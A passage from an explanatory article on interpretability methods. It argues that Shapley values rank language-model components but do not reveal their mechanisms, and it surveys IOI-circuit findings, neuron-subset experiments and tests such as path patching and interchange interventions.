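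The large negative unique part of head 6 in layer 9 has been linked to backup behaviour. But *Interpretability in the Wild* identifies that head as one of the three main name movers, so the score alone did not lead to the right role.

The pair scores were more informative. Induction and S-inhibition heads had an average synergy of 0.38 and almost no redundancy. The induction head and the duplicate-token head, which both detect the repeated name, had a redundancy of 0.23 and no synergy, so they seem to substitute for each other. Aghilar and colleagues also describe pairs within a role as mostly redundant, but synergy was higher than redundancy on average among the name movers (0.27 against 0.17) and the S-inhibition heads (0.20 against 0.04).

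Extending the game to all 26 heads of the circuit reduced the solo effect of head 6 in layer 8 from 0.47 to 0.02. Pairs of an induction head and a duplicate-token head now averaged 0.20 for synergy and 0.24 for redundancy.

A head's interaction score does not identify its role either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found positive interaction effects for the heads that detect the repeated name and for the negative name movers. The heads that detect the repeated name help the task through the S-inhibition heads. The negative name movers harm it, and the S-inhibition heads increase that harm. Ablating one S-inhibition head halved the harm from head 7 of layer 10, from 1.25 to 0.62.

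### What a component does

Some components score highly because much of the network depends on them, whatever the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small could lose any single MLP layer except the first and still do well on the IOI task. The first MLP also ranked highest for factual recall in *Beyond Importance*. A component that matters this much for two unrelated tasks probably does general work, such as processing each word for later layers. To check, a researcher can compute its Shapley value on unrelated tasks, or replace its activation with one from another prompt of the same task. The second check showed that the capital-city neurons Yavuz studied mattered only under zero ablation.

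A Shapley value also doesn't show what a component reads or writes. Suppose two heads each have a value of −1 on the IOI task. One might attend to the correct name and lower its score, while the other attends to the wrong name and raises its score. Both lower the logit difference by the same amount.

*Interpretability in the Wild* needed other evidence to tell such heads apart. The name movers' average attention weight on the correct name was 0.59, and the more a head attended to a name, the more its output favoured that name. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the model's internal representation of a name through the weights that determine a head's output, then checked whether the same name was among the five most favoured tokens. This was true of over 95% of names for each of the three name movers, compared with under 20% for an average head. The negative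 name movers reached 98% when the sign of the output was reversed, so they also copy names, but lower those names' scores.

A component's Shapley value can also include effects that do not occur in normal use, which is what a mechanism is supposed to describe. In many coalitions, the component can act as a backup that is normally dormant, or affect the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes between harmless and harmful departures from the network's natural states. For instance, if a later layer depends only on the sum of two activations, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not affect that layer. A departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, which may even produce the output that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. Whether a departure matters also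 depends on the claim, since one that cancels out in the layer's output can still invalidate a statement about a single weight in that layer.

### Different components, same behaviour

Yavuz tested whether a group of components that produces a behaviour is the only mechanism for it, using the same two-step questions used to compare zero ablation with resampling. One example is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question that a model answered correctly, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, replacing the activations of each subset with those from a question about the intermediate step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In this example, the answer counts as flipped if the model then prefers Simba to Scar.

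| Model | Questions | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by 12 random neurons | Smallest subset that flips the answer | Flipped questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 0 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 0 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two separate sets of neurons could each flip the answer on their own. A list of 12 Shapley values would not show this directly.

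Two non-overlapping subsets can each flip an answer without either being a backup for the other. The effect of a subset was close to a scaled sum of its neurons' separate effects, and an answer flips once the total passes a threshold. If the effects added up exactly and none were negative, two such subsets could exist only if the whole group moved the margin between the two answers by more than twice its original size, which is easier when the margin is small. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 and for 4 of the 13 with a larger one, although Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data.

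These results apply only to the 12 selected neurons. Yavuz chose them mainly for their individual effects, so the selection may have missed neurons that work only in combination. Yavuz also identified the non-overlapping subsets from the margin, without checking the model's generated text.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched the whole of GPT-2 small for sets of edges that can perform the IOI task with every other edge set to zero. They found one set, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both reached 100% accuracy. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two sets, about twice the overlap of two random sets of these sizes. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found a set of only three edges that performs the task, and they still found good sets when any one of the three was excluded.

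They argue that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, but their own results leave room for doubt. Removing the first set from the full network leaves 93% of the second set's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. The second set therefore works when almost everything else is off, but not when the rest of the network is running without the first set. Because the method optimises for any subnetwork that can do the task, it may find some that the intact model doesn't use.

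### Ranking as a first step

Shapley values can still be used to choose components for closer study, as Ghorbani and Zou did. Finding the parts that matter and explaining them are separate tasks. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a behaviour, without considering what those parts compute, and call it a natural first step towards analysing mechanisms. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same limited aim. It ablates subsets of heads and attributes the changes in task accuracy to individual heads, assuming that only a few heads matter.

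A ranking of components can be right without explaining how they work. Giving each component 1/2 is correct in both the AND circuit and the OR circuit, since the two components matter equally. The right test of a ranking is whether it predicts the effect of removing components, as in the experiment that disabled Inception-v3 by ablating 30 filters. This defence of rankings doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues, who question whether Shapley values measure importance well at all, and it doesn't cover papers that infer a component's role from its value.

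### Tests that establish a mechanism

Each of the following tests answers a question that a Shapley value leaves open.

| Test | Question | Result that counts against the proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Through which connections does the effect travel? | Changing the supposedly irrelevant paths changes the output |
| Interchange intervention | Does this component hold the information that the explanation assigns to it? | Swapping its activation does not produce the predicted answer |
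| Faithfulness | Can the circuit do the task without the rest of the network? | Performance falls when the researcher ablates everything else |
| Completeness | Does the circuit include everything the model uses for the task? | The circuit and the full model respond differently to the same removals |
| Minimality | Does every part of the circuit matter? | Some part is irrelevant to the task |

In Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' version of path patching, the researcher states a hypothesis about which paths from input to output matter. The model then runs on one prompt, while all the remaining paths carry activations from a different prompt. If the hypothesis is right, the output hardly changes.

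They applied this to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan". According to the standard explanation, one head records which token came before each position. A later head, called an induction head, uses this record to find what followed the earlier "N" and copies it. In a small two-layer transformer, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to the current token, along with a few similar ones, raised this to 49%. The weakest part was still the paths that determine which token the head matches, which accounted for only 56% of their part of the effect, compared with 86% for the paths that supply the information to be copied.

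To test a proposed mechanism with interchange interventions, the researcher writes it as a simple algorithm and links each of the algorithm's variables to a component. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the test as activation patching, then comparing the result with that of the same swap in the algorithm.

For the IOI task, the algorithm finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. Suppose the S-inhibition heads carry the identity of the repeated name. On a prompt that repeats "John", the model answers "Mary", but copying in these heads' activations from a prompt that repeats "Mary" should make it answer "John". This prediction is more specific than the drop in performance expected from ablation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures success by the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

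The test is weaker when the researcher has too much freedom in how to link variables to activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* cites a result by Sutter and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear mapping can match any algorithm to a network. A convincing result therefore needs a simple mapping, fixed in advance or tested on new inputs.

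*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced faithfulness, completeness and minimality as criteria for checking its 26-head circuit for the IOI task. Faithfulness alone is a weak standard, because a simpler circuit in the same study was also faithful but did worse on the other tests. The 26-head circuit did better but still failed the hardest tests, even though the researchers had traced its connections and tested the functions of its heads. Gong and colleagues later took an incomplete version of the circuit and added heads from their search for backups, which reduced one measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.
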